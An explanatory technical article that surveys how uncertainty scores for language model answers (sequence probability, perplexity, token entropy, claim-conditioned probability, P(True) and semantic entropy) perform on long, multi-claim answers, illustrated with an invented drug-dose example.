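# Evaluating uncertainty estimators for long language model answers in specialised domains

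## What an uncertainty score is asked to do with a long answer

An uncertainty estimator gives a language model's answer, or part of the answer, a score meant to rise with the chance of error. Some estimators instead report a confidence score, which is meant to rise with the chance of being correct. Developers use these scores to decide when a system should withhold an answer, look the matter up, or pass the question to a person. The scores are appealing because they come from the model's own behaviour and can be calculated without a reference book or an expert, even when nobody present knows the answer.

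Researchers designed and tested most estimators on short answers, such as a name, a date or a single sentence. A doctor who asks about a drug gets a long answer, which here means several sentences that make more than one factual claim. A claim is the smallest statement that a reader could check as true or false by itself. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Kang, Bakman and colleagues (2025) judge that long answers matter more in practice and have had less study. Long answers are also harder to mark because they mix true and false claims. In *SelfCheckGPT*, Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) had GPT-3 write 238 encyclopaedia-style passages and checked all 1,908 sentences by hand. They rated 27% accurate, 33% partly wrong and 40% wrong throughout. GPT-3 and these error rates are long obsolete, but the mixture of truth and error is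 the difficulty that long answers pose for any uncertainty score.

### How a model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, often three or four characters long. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), illustrates this step with a vocabulary of only four words. After "So long and thanks for", the network gives each word a raw score, called a logit: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, here 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A four-sentence answer takes dozens of rounds, and the probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities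 of its tokens.

The simplest way to pick is to take the most probable token every time, which is called greedy decoding. It tends to produce generic, repetitive text, so most systems sample instead: they draw the next token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. "All" would come out 44 times in a hundred and "that" eight times. A setting called temperature, written τ, controls how adventurous the draw is. The software divides each logit $u_i$ by τ before applying softmax:

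$$p_i = \frac{e^{u_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{u_j/\tau}}$$

At τ = 1 the probabilities don't change. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at τ = 0.1 it reaches 0.95. At τ = 10 the four words have nearly equal probabilities, between 0.23 and 0.27. "Temperature 0" usually means greedy decoding, the limit as τ approaches 0.

The same question yields different answers mainly because the model samples each token. Small differences also grow, because every later token depends on the ones before it.

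Even temperature 0 does not guarantee a repeatable answer. In a September 2025 post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch changes the order in which it adds numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different total, which occasionally changes which token ranks highest. When the company's engineers kept the order of addition constant, all 1,000 answers were identical. Both birthplaces are correct, so the answers diverged because of wording rather than ignorance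 of Feynman's life.

Outsiders cannot always see a model's token probabilities or adjust its temperature. Anthropic tells developers in its documentation to leave out the temperature setting when they call Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI's API does not support token probabilities with reasoning models, according to an error message quoted in the developer forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, though one contributor still obtained some from GPT-5.1. Where the probabilities are hidden, an estimator has to work from the text alone, usually by comparing several of the model's answers to the same question.

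### Hallucination, confabulation and plain error

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning. In the broad sense, it means fluent model text that is not supported by the facts or by the source the model was meant to use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods and treat them as a special case of error. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three wrong dates (3 July, 15 June and 1 January), when his birthday is in autumn.

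Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use a narrower term for this kind of failure, "confabulation", which means a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary. A claim is arbitrary if it changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed used for sampling. In their example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes correctly names the protein variant KRAS G12C and sometimes incorrectly names KRAS G12D, under identical instructions. The term excludes errors learned from bad training data, falsehoods produced in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

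In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) define hallucination differently, according to what the text should be consistent with. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the material in the prompt or is not supported by it. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data. They treat factuality, meaning whether the text is true of the world, as a separate matter. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. That answer is false after the Paris games of 2024, but it is consistent with the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. In another, a model is given a document that places the 2024 games on Mars. When asked where the games were held according to the document, it answers "Paris", which is true but counts as a hallucination under their definition. Kang and colleagues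 would count the Tokyo answer as a hallucination, because their definition includes contradictions of real-world facts. Anyone comparing two detection studies therefore has to check which definition each one used.

A score that measures variation can detect an error only if the model's probabilities are spread out at the point where the error occurs. Confabulations meet this condition by definition. Birthdays are the clearest example, because they follow no pattern that would let a model infer one it has not learned. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the model should be expected to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after pretraining. Nothing favours one wrong date over another, so the model's answers should vary when the question is repeated.

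A learned misconception is the opposite case. The model gives the wrong answer a high probability and repeats it when asked again. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error, meaning that the model's greedy answer is wrong and 15 further samples at temperature 0.5 all mean the same thing. Measures of disagreement between samples cannot flag such an error. The stale answer about Tokyo would probably belong here too. Detecting these errors requires information from outside the model's own samples, which a second model could provide. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

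Comparing several sampled answers may or may not reveal a conflict with a supplied source. If the model follows the document in some samples and its training data in others, the samples will disagree. If it follows its training data every time, they will not, although a simple comparison with the document would expose the conflict at once. Sampling can also miss invented content. Bang and colleagues describe a model that is asked about a nonexistent bookstore and describes its collection. The details may well change from one sample to the next, while the false premise that the shop exists appears in all of them.

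Replies can also vary without any of them being wrong. If a user asks for a good novel about the sea, ten different replies may all be fine. This kind of variation comes from the question itself and is called aleatoric uncertainty. Only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from missing knowledge, is a reason to distrust the answer, but a simple count of differing replies includes both.

### The basic test

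To test an estimator, researchers have a model answer a set of questions, compute a score for each answer, and mark each answer right or wrong. They then check whether the wrong answers got higher scores. Farquhar and colleagues used 400 test questions from each of several collections. For each question, they drew one answer at temperature 0.1, as the model's best attempt, and marked it. They computed the score from ten other answers, drawn at temperature 1, rather than from the marked answer. The score was semantic entropy, which measures how far sampled answers differ in meaning.

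The usual summary of such a test is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen correct one, counting ties as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. To use the score, a developer picks a threshold, and the system flags every answer that scores above it.

### An answer with one wrong dose

With a one-word answer it is fairly clear what the score is about. Consider instead an invented drug, dorvexatine, whose correct dose is 4 mg once a day. A patient asks a model about it and reads:

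> Dorvexatine is a tablet for high blood pressure. It widens the blood vessels, and the liver breaks it down. Adults take 40 mg once a day. It can cause dizziness, and pregnant women should not take it.

These four sentences contain eight claims: the drug comes as a tablet, it treats high blood pressure, it widens blood vessels, the liver breaks it down, the dose is 40 mg, patients take it once a day, it can cause dizziness, and it is unsuitable in pregnancy. Seven are true, but the stated dose is ten times too high.

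A single score for a whole answer might represent the chance that it contains at least one error, or the share of its claims that are wrong. If one of eight claims is wrong, the ideal score under the first reading is the maximum, just as it would be if all eight were wrong. Under the second, it is one in eight. The difference between the readings grows quickly as answers get longer. If each of eight claims independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, the expected share of wrong claims is 5%, but the chance of at least one error is about 34%. Both numbers are accurate, but a reader who mistakes one for the other will be badly misled. Neither reflects how serious an error is, although a mistake about the dose could put someone in hospital while a mistake about dizziness is a nuisance.

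The score might describe the question rather than this particular answer. Kang and colleagues distinguish scores for a question together with a particular answer from scores for the question alone, which reflect how unreliable the model's responses to it tend to be. A score for the question alone would be the same whether the patient received the version with 40 mg or a version with 4 mg. It could serve as a warning to take care with dorvexatine, but the patient could not use it to work out which sentence to doubt.

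Long answers also vary in what they mention. One sampled answer about a drug may cover storage and another interactions with alcohol, and both may be entirely true. Farquhar and colleagues noted this problem with biographies, where a regenerated sentence might describe the person's profession instead of their family. A score that counts such differences as disagreement will be high for reasons unrelated to the dose.

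### Five premises

Researchers seldom write out the full argument for using these scores to warn people about wrong answers. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) remark in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* that researchers often take the link between uncertainty and hallucination for granted. The argument has five premises.

1. **A model that lacks the knowledge will vary.** Manakul and colleagues gave the reasoning in 2023. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model that has met the name many times puts a high probability on "footballer". After "John Smith is a", the probabilities are flat, and whatever word comes out is likely to be wrong. Samples about Messi should therefore agree and samples about Smith diverge. The same intuition still guides current work; *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) restates it almost unchanged.

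2. **The score captures that variation, and not wording or length.** "Paris" and "It's Paris" differ as strings and agree as answers. Length intrudes as well, because the probability of a text is a product of numbers below one and shrinks with every token added. The dorvexatine answer should score high because the dose is unstable, and for no other reason.

3. **The labels record real errors.** Somebody, or some program, has to decide whether an answer with seven true claims and one false one counts as right or wrong. The test can be no better than that decision.

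4. **AUROC measures what the user needs.** The patient has one answer and wants to know whether to swallow 40 mg. AUROC describes how well a score ranks wrong answers above right ones across a whole collection. The premise is that success at ranking amounts to help with the decision.

5. **All this carries over to specialised domains and adapted models.** Farquhar and colleagues report that their method generalises robustly to tasks it has not seen, and one of their question collections comes from the life sciences. A hospital or a law firm needs rather more than this. Its questions are narrower and its answers longer, and its model may have had further training on the texts of the field.

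A published AUROC depends on all of the first three premises, so a reader cannot tell from it which one failed. A low AUROC may mean that the model made the same errors each time, that the score tracked length, or that the labels were poor. A high AUROC can also be misleading. Agnimo and colleagues note that earlier comparisons of estimators were sensitive to both response length and how correctness was judged. If longer answers get higher uncertainty scores, and the labelling method also marks them wrong more often, the scores and labels will agree regardless of the model's knowledge of the drug.

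## Confidence and entropy computed from token probabilities

The uncertainty scores that need the least computation are simple functions of the probabilities that the model has already calculated for each token in its answer. These probabilities should be low where the model lacks knowledge, but they are also low wherever the model could have phrased the same thing in several ways, which happens very often in a long answer.

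### The probability of the whole answer

Call the question $x$ and the tokens of the answer $y_1$ to $y_T$. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the model gave to token $y_t$, given the question and all the earlier tokens. The sequence probability is the product:

$$P(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t$$

The answer's probability $P(y \mid x)$ serves directly as a confidence score. For an uncertainty score, researchers use $1 - P(y \mid x)$ or the negative logarithm $-\log P(y \mid x)$, which rank answers in the same order.

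Suppose the model gives every token a probability of 0.9. A 20-token answer then has a sequence probability of about 0.12, and a 200-token answer has a sequence probability of about 7 in ten billion, although the model is equally sure of each token. Uncertainty measured as the negative natural log of these probabilities rises from 2.1 to 21.1, in exact proportion to length.

The sequence probability of a 200-token answer is the chance that the model, sampling at temperature 1, would write exactly those tokens again. It is tiny because there are countless ways to describe a blood-pressure tablet in four sentences, so any one of them is improbable. Sequence probability can also be higher for a doubtful answer than for a confident one. If a model gives the dose in a 20-token answer a probability of 0.2 and every other token 0.9, the sequence probability is 0.027. A 60-token answer in which every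 token has a probability of 0.9 gets only 0.0018, so the answer with the doubtful dose is fifteen times more probable. Bouchard and Chauhan (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Language Models*, similarly object that sequence probability penalises the longer of two answers with the same meaning.

### Averaging over the tokens

The usual remedy is to take the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is the sequence probability raised to the power $1/T$. Perplexity is the same quantity turned upside down:

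$$\mathrm{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right)$$

With every token at 0.9, the geometric mean is 0.9 and the perplexity 1.11, whether the answer has 20 tokens or 200.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, in *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023), interpret dividing by length as asserting that the expected uncertainty of a text does not depend on its length. Whether that is reasonable depends on what the score is for. An answer with twenty claims has more chances to contain an error than one with eight, so a score for "at least one error" should rise with length, but a score for the share of wrong claims need not. Bakman and colleagues point out in *MARS* (2024) that the geometric mean is not the probability of anything, so a value of 0.97 doesn't mean that the answer has a 97% chance of being right.

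A worse defect of averaging is that it hides local errors in long answers. Suppose that 199 tokens in a 200-token medical answer have a probability of 0.98 and the token for the dose has 0.2. The doubtful dose lowers the geometric mean only from 0.980 to 0.972. A slightly unusual prose style could put all 200 tokens at 0.97, and that answer would score as more uncertain, although none of its tokens is doubtful and the dose is the one number that could hurt the patient.

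One response is to weight the tokens unequally. Kang and colleagues describe two methods, MARS and TokenSAR, that raise each token's probability to its own power instead of using $1/T$ for all. MARS gives more weight to tokens that directly answer the question, and TokenSAR to tokens that matter most to the meaning. If the dose received half the total weight in the example above, the score would fall from 0.972 to about 0.44. But these methods need a way to identify the dose as the token that matters, and in an answer with eight claims, nearly every claim has a crucial token.

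A cruder method uses only the lowest token probability in the answer. In the example this is 0.2, so the uncertain dose is no longer hidden. But low probabilities also occur at harmless choices of wording, and longer texts contain more of these. If one token in a hundred is a harmless choice with a probability below 0.2, a 20-token answer has an 18% chance of containing at least one, and a 200-token answer has an 87% chance. Bouchard and Chauhan tested the minimum on short answers from Gemini 1.0 Pro, an old model. The minimum did very well on one set of factual questions but ranked near the bottom on school mathematics problems.

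Averaging over tokens doesn't remove the effect of length. In *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 8B translate sentences, summarise news articles and solve mathematics problems, using 2,000 examples from each dataset. They then fitted a straight line relating each uncertainty score to output length. Uncertainty based on sequence probability rose with length, as expected. Perplexity and mean token entropy, which averages the spread of the model's probabilities at each position, fell with length, so longer texts looked more certain under the scores meant to correct for length. Differences in quality can't explain this result in translation, where quality hardly varied with length.

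Their correction subtracts the fitted line from the score. This works for translation, but in the mathematics problems longer solutions really were wrong more often, so subtracting the whole trend would discard useful information. For such tasks they fit a second line to the measured quality and add that part of the trend back. This requires a set of marked answers, and the correction will be wrong if the marking method is itself biased by length. Their texts were also shorter than many long answers, and the summaries were only single sentences.

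### Entropy at a single position

Perplexity uses only the probability of the token that the model picked. Token entropy uses the whole distribution over the vocabulary $V$ at that position:

$$H_t = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)\,\log p(v \mid y_{<t}, x)$$

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when all tokens are equally likely. The four words in the previous section's example have probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08, which give an entropy of 1.21 using natural logarithms, close to the maximum of 1.39 for four words.

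Confidence and entropy can disagree. Suppose the model outputs "40" as the dose with a probability of 0.2. If "4" had the remaining 0.8, the entropy is only 0.50, because most of the probability was on "4", even though the sampler drew "40". If four other doses had 0.2 each, the entropy is 1.61. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) draws the corresponding distinction between uncertainty, the spread of what the model might output, and confidence, its belief that a particular output is correct. A patient who reads "40 mg" needs to know the confidence in that dose, and the low entropy in the first case would be falsely reassuring.

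Researchers score an answer by the mean or maximum of its token entropies. Like perplexity, the mean changes little when a long answer contains one uncertain token. One position with an entropy of 1.6 among 199 positions at 0.1 raises it from 0.100 to 0.108. The maximum detects that position, but it also detects any position where many wordings were possible, such as the start of a sentence.

Low entropy does not rule out that the model has learned a misconception. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that a claim can be false even when each of its tokens is highly likely given the ones before it.

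### Entropy over sampled answers

Predictive entropy applies the same formula to whole answers instead of tokens:

$$H(Y \mid x) = -\sum_{y} P(y \mid x)\,\log P(y \mid x)$$

The sum runs over every text the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{1000}$ possible texts of 200 tokens, so nobody can calculate it exactly. Malinin and Gales, in *Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (2020), estimate it by sampling. The model writes $B$ answers, and the estimate is the average of their negative log probabilities:

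$$H(Y \mid x) \approx -\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\log P(y^{(b)} \mid x)$$

They also give a version that divides each log probability by the answer's length. Both versions give a score for the question, not for the particular answer a patient received.

Predictive entropy also includes uncertainty about wording. If a model answers "4 mg" and "40 mg" half the time each, the entropy is 0.69 nats. If it is certain of the dose but divides its answers equally between "4 mg", "4 milligrams", "four mg" and "four milligrams", the entropy is 1.39 nats, twice as high. Answers of several sentences have far more equivalent phrasings.

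Sampling more answers may not improve uncertainty estimates enough to justify the extra computation, even on short questions. Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026), in *Probabilities Are All You Need*, compared several scores on three sets of factual questions with five open models from 2023 and 2024. Predictive entropy over ten answers averaged an AUROC of 0.60, and the length-normalised version did no better. The negative log probability of the single most likely answer reached 0.72. Their own method, a lower bound on the entropy that uses only the most probable samples, reached 0.74. They generated the ten answers with a search procedure designed to make them differ, which may have lowered the AUROC of predictive entropy. On long answers, the negative log probability would mostly measure length.

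### Claim-conditioned probability

In *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*, Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) tried to remove irrelevant doubt from the token probabilities themselves. A model writing a biography may be unsure whether to mention the person's field of study or year of graduation next, whether to write "art" or "painting", or whether the person studied painting or sculpture. Only the last kind of doubt concerns whether the claim is true.

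Their score, claim-conditioned probability (CCP), works word by word. The software takes the ten most probable alternatives for a word and puts each in its place. An entailment model, which judges whether one text follows from another, contradicts it or is neutral to it, then compares each new version with the original. Alternatives that entail the original count as the same meaning. Alternatives that contradict it count as a rival version of the same claim. Neutral alternatives would have started some other claim, so the software drops them:

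$$\mathrm{CCP}(y_t) = \frac{\sum_{\text{entail}} p}{\sum_{\text{entail}} p + \sum_{\text{contradict}} p}$$

CCP can separate doubt about a fact from doubt about wording. Suppose that after "Adults take" the model gives "40" a probability of 0.30, "forty" 0.05, "4" 0.15, "it" 0.35 and "the" 0.15. The plain probability of "40" is 0.30. For CCP, "40" and "forty" agree, "4" contradicts them, and the other two are neutral, so the result is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70. Suppose also that in "It widens the blood vessels" the model gives "widens" a probability of 0.40, "dilates" 0.35, "expands" 0.15 and a neutral word 0.10. The plain probability of "widens" is 0.40, nearly as low as that of the dose, but its CCP is 1 because "dilates" and "expands" agree with it and no alternative contradicts it.

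Common function words such as "the" automatically get a CCP of 1. The uncertainty of a claim is one minus the product of the CCPs of its words. Because the product covers only one claim, the CCPs of words elsewhere in the answer do not raise or lower it.

Fadeeva and colleagues asked four models for English biographies of 100 famous people and labelled the claims with FActScore, an automatic checker that uses Wikipedia. CCP's AUROC was 0.66 for Mistral 7B, 0.66 for Vicuna 13B, 0.71 for Jais 13B and 0.58 for GPT-3.5, compared with 0.59, 0.60, 0.64 and 0.54 for the claim's sequence probability. Perplexity and maximum entropy scored about the same as sequence probability. On 100 Vicuna claims checked by hand, CCP scored 0.78 and sequence probability 0.67. That sample is small, but CCP also did better for every model and in Chinese, Arabic and Russian. Computing CCP added 8% to the running time.

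Removing the uncertainty about wording and topic helps, which confirms that this uncertainty distorts the simpler scores. The remaining signal is still modest. CCP can only use alternative values to which the model assigns some probability. If the model assigned no probability to "4", the CCP for "40" would be 1 and the tenfold overdose would be scored as certain.

### Asking the model about its own answer

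A developer can also ask the model whether an answer is right, instead of interpreting the answer's own probabilities. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced a score for this, called P(True), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They show the model the question with a proposed answer and ask whether the answer is true or false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "True" as its reply. Because this reply is a single token, computing the score doesn't require multiplying many token probabilities together.

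"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" tested P(True), the probability a model assigns to "True" when asked whether its own answer is correct. The tests used models of up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, mathematics word problems and code. The largest model gave correct answers higher P(True) values than wrong ones, and it did better when it first saw several of its other attempts at the same question. These results used prompts with worked examples, and without the examples the probabilities matched the actual success rate less well. In Fadeeva and colleagues' test on single claims from biographies, P(True) had a ROC-AUC of 0.53 to 0.61, no better overall than sequence probability.

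Stated confidence does not require access to token probabilities, because the model writes a number from 0% to 100% or picks a phrase from a scale such as "very low" to "very high".

When an answer is partly right, a score from either method could mean the expected share of correct claims or the probability that every claim is correct. Suppose a model is certain of seven claims about dorvexatine and gives the eighth, the dose, a 50% chance of being correct. It could accurately answer "How confident are you in this answer?" with either 94% or 50%, and neither number would show the patient that the dose is the doubtful claim. P(True) has a similar problem because neither "true" nor "false" accurately describes an answer with seven true claims and one false one. A developer can reduce the ambiguity by defining the question more carefully or asking about each claim separately.

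Confidence estimates also tend to be too high. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested six open models on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a 57-subject test of general knowledge. They placed each of the four options either in the model's own earlier reply or in the user's message, and asked the model how likely it was to be correct. Confidence in the same option was higher when it appeared in the model's reply, by 16 percentage points with P(True), 18 with stated percentages and 27 with verbal scales. Only one option can be right, so the four confidences should add up to 100%, but for answers attributed to the model they added up to between 198% and 315%, depending on the method.

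The effect also appeared in GPT-5.2, at 8, 11 and 22 points, and in mathematics problems and questions without listed options. Moving the answer into the user's message reduced the overconfidence without extra computation, although the totals still exceeded 100%. The answers were identical in both conditions, which points to attribution as the cause, but the prompts also differed slightly, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other. Kadavath and colleagues had found a related problem in models that could not tell who had written a text. A model's own samples tend to look plausible to it, presumably because it produced them by picking probable tokens. Both effects can bias a chat assistant's judgement of its own answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied questions with one correct answer, so the size of the bias for answers of several sentences is unknown.

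### Can token scores find the wrong words in a long text?

The HalluEntity benchmark tests whether token scores can locate errors inside a long text. To build it, Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, divided 157 ChatGPT-written biographies into 18,785 "entities", units of meaning that average 1.6 words. GPT-4o labelled each entity using existing true-or-false labels for the facts in each biography, and the researchers corrected the results by hand. About 15% of the entities were wrong.

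They then ran the biographies through 17 open models, including Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2, and recorded the probabilities these models gave to ChatGPT's words. An entity's score is the average over its tokens. They tested the negative log probability of each token, token entropy, CCP, and two scores that take context into account. The first, SAR, weights each token by how much the meaning of the sentence changes when the token is removed. The second, Focus, scores only keywords, such as names and numbers, adjusts for how common each word is, and passes uncertainty on from earlier words to later ones that depend on them.

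The table gives the results with Llama 3 8B, at the threshold that best balanced precision (the share of flagged entities that were wrong) and recall (the share of wrong entities that the score flagged). The last two columns apply these rates to an average biography, which has 120 entities, 18 of them wrong.

| Score | AUROC | Precision | Recall | Entities flagged | Of these, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
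| Negative log probability | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 74 | 13 |
| Token entropy | 0.57 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 91 | 15 |
| CCP | 0.57 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 120 | 18 |
| SAR | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.51 | 35 | 9 |
| Focus | 0.78 | 0.38 | 0.66 | 31 | 12 |

Plain token probabilities flag far too many entities. A reader would have to check 74 of the 120 to find 13 errors. For claim-conditioned probability (CCP), the best threshold amounted to flagging everything. The choice of scoring model mattered much less than the choice of score, and larger models were seldom noticeably better.

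The later journal version, *HalluEntity* (Yeh et al., 2025), explains the false alarms with the example of an actress "appearing in films such as" followed by three titles. Any of the three could come first, so each has a low probability at that point even though all are correct. The models were also least confident in the opening words of a sentence, where only 9% of the words were wrong, and more confident towards the end, where 36% were.

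These numbers are weaker evidence of how well a model's token probabilities flag its own errors, because ChatGPT wrote the text and other models scored it. Fadeeva and colleagues had already objected to this kind of test on the grounds that the scoring model might have generated something quite different. The probabilities Llama assigns to a ChatGPT sentence don't measure ChatGPT's uncertainty. This may help explain why CCP did so much worse here than in Fadeeva and colleagues' experiments, where each model scored its own text. It does little to improve the case for the plain scores, which ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 when FActScore labelled the English biographies and from 0.65 to 0.69 on the 100 hand-checked claims.

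The results for SAR and Focus support the view that token probabilities contain useful information once a method accounts for context. Focus cut the number of flagged entities by more than half while finding nearly as many errors, and it scored best in every model family. But part of its gain probably has little to do with uncertainty. The benchmark counts neutral words such as "he" and "on" as correct, and Focus ignores them, so it would have an advantage even if its scores for names and numbers were random. It still raised many false alarms on names and often missed errors in verbs and adverbs. SAR had a different weakness. It gave little weight to "Santa" in "Santa Cruz" because removing the word hardly changes the meaning of the sentence.

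All five scores did poorly where errors were rare. In biographies with fewer than 10% of entities wrong, their F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was only about 0.2. An answer with one wrong dose among many correct details would have a similarly low error rate.

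## Semantic entropy and agreement between whole answers

Semantic entropy is meant to remove uncertainty about wording by comparing several sampled answers and counting their distinct meanings. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced the method in *Semantic Uncertainty*, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024. It works fairly well on one-sentence answers, but the step that decides whether two answers mean the same thing causes problems with longer ones.

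### The algorithm

The software first has the model answer the same question several times, usually ten, leaving out the least probable tokens.

The software then sorts the answers into groups, using an entailment model to compare them in pairs. An answer joins a group only if it and the group's first member entail each other, and an answer that matches no group starts a new one. The software puts the question before both answers because "Paris" alone is not a statement, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails "The capital of France is Paris". Comparing each new answer only with the first member of each group saves time, and ten answers need at most 45 comparisons.

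Finally, the software adds up the probabilities of the answers $y$ in each group $C$ and takes the entropy over the groups:

$$P(C \mid x) = \sum_{y \in C} P(y \mid x), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(x) = -\sum_{C} P(C \mid x)\,\log P(C \mid x)$$

The second sum is defined over every meaning the model could express, but in practice it covers only the groups among the samples, and the software rescales their probabilities to add up to one. Farquhar and colleagues use length-normalised probabilities. The 2023 version took a plain average of the groups' log probabilities, while the 2024 version weights each group by its probability. Farquhar and colleagues report in a blog post that this change gave much better results. They estimate that the whole method takes very roughly ten times as much computation as generating a single answer.

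A discrete version needs no token probabilities. It estimates a group's probability as its share of the samples, so a group with six of ten answers gets 0.6. In the 2024 experiments, it performed about as well as the full version.

Suppose a model answers "What is the daily dose of dorvexatine?" ten times. Six answers give 4 mg in various wordings, three give 40 mg and one gives 10 mg. The discrete semantic entropy is

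$$-(0.6\ln 0.6 + 0.3\ln 0.3 + 0.1\ln 0.1) = 0.90$$

With ten samples, the score ranges from 0, if all agree on the dose, to ln 10 = 2.30, if all give different doses.

This ceiling matters when a question has many possible answers. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) notes that the counting version underestimates the true entropy when samples are few, and treats the shortfall as roughly constant for a fixed number of samples. That is reasonable if the questions have similar numbers of possible meanings, but otherwise the shortfall can vary widely. A question with 100 equally likely meanings has a true entropy of 4.61 and one with a million has 13.82, but ten samples would give both a score close to 2.30.

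### Results on answers of one sentence

The first experiments supported the premise that a model's answers will vary when it lacks the knowledge. In *Semantic Uncertainty*, the 30-billion-parameter model OPT answered each trivia question ten times. The samples contained an average of 1.89 different meanings when the model's main answer was right and 3.89 when it was wrong. Counting the meanings gave an AUROC of 0.79, and semantic entropy gave 0.83. On questions about a supplied passage, the difference was smaller, with 1.27 meanings when the main answer was right and 1.77 when it was wrong. Counting gave an AUROC of 0.66 on these questions, and semantic entropy gave 0.77.

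In their 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested answers of about one sentence, averaging 96 characters. They used five question sets: TriviaQA (trivia), SQuAD (facts from Wikipedia), BioASQ (life sciences), NQ-Open (real Google searches) and SVAMP (school arithmetic word problems). They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions because the models made too few errors when given them. The six models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, Falcon Instruct with 7 and 40 billion, and Mistral Instruct with 7 billion. GPT-4 marked each answer by comparing it with a reference answer.

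Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 across the 30 combinations of model and question set. The averages were lower for P(True) with up to 20 worked examples in the prompt (0.698), ordinary predictive entropy with length normalisation (0.691), and embedding regression (0.687). Embedding regression trains a simple classifier to predict errors from hidden states, the internal numbers the model computes while processing and generating text. Semantic entropy's AUROC stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for every model family and size.

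All six models are now obsolete, but the comparison with predictive entropy still supports grouping answers by meaning. Both scores used the same samples, so the gain of 0.10 came from the grouping. The result is much weaker evidence that grouping helps when several claims in an answer can vary at once.

### Why whole paragraphs rarely match

Two paragraphs entail each other only if they make the same claims. Suppose one answer about dorvexatine mentions dizziness and another, otherwise identical, leaves it out. The first entails the second but not the reverse, so they go into different groups, even if both are true and the model is certain of every claim in them.

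The number of possible groups grows very fast. *A statistically consistent measure of semantic uncertainty using Language Models* (2025) illustrates this with artificial texts that each list some of a person's hobbies in random order. Two texts have the same meaning only if they list exactly the same hobbies, so choosing $M$ hobbies from $N$ gives $\binom{N}{M}$ meanings. Suppose a model knows 16 true facts about a drug and mentions eight of them at random each time. It has 12,870 possible selections, so the chance that at least two of ten answers match is only about one in 290. The ten samples almost always form ten groups and score 2.30, the same score a model would get if it invented every detail.

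Real models are more repetitive than that, because they tend to mention the main facts every time. But even a little variety can make most pairs of answers differ in content. If a model includes each of eight claims 90% of the time, independently of the others, two of its answers have the same content only about 20% of the time.

If semantic entropy is 2.30 for every question, every comparison between a right and a wrong answer is a tie, and the AUROC is exactly 0.5. Using token probabilities instead of counts hardly changes the entropy. With ten separate groups, five with a length-normalised probability of 0.75 and five with 0.85, it is 2.301 instead of 2.303. The small differences between questions then come from the token probabilities, not from agreement among the answers.

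A looser grouping rule can make the opposite error and merge answers that disagree. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* converts each answer into a vector and merges answers whose cosine similarity is above 0.75. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. Two four-sentence answers that differ only in the dose share almost all their words, so a rule like this would probably merge them. If it merges all ten samples, the entropy is zero even when half give the dose as 4 mg and half as 40 mg.

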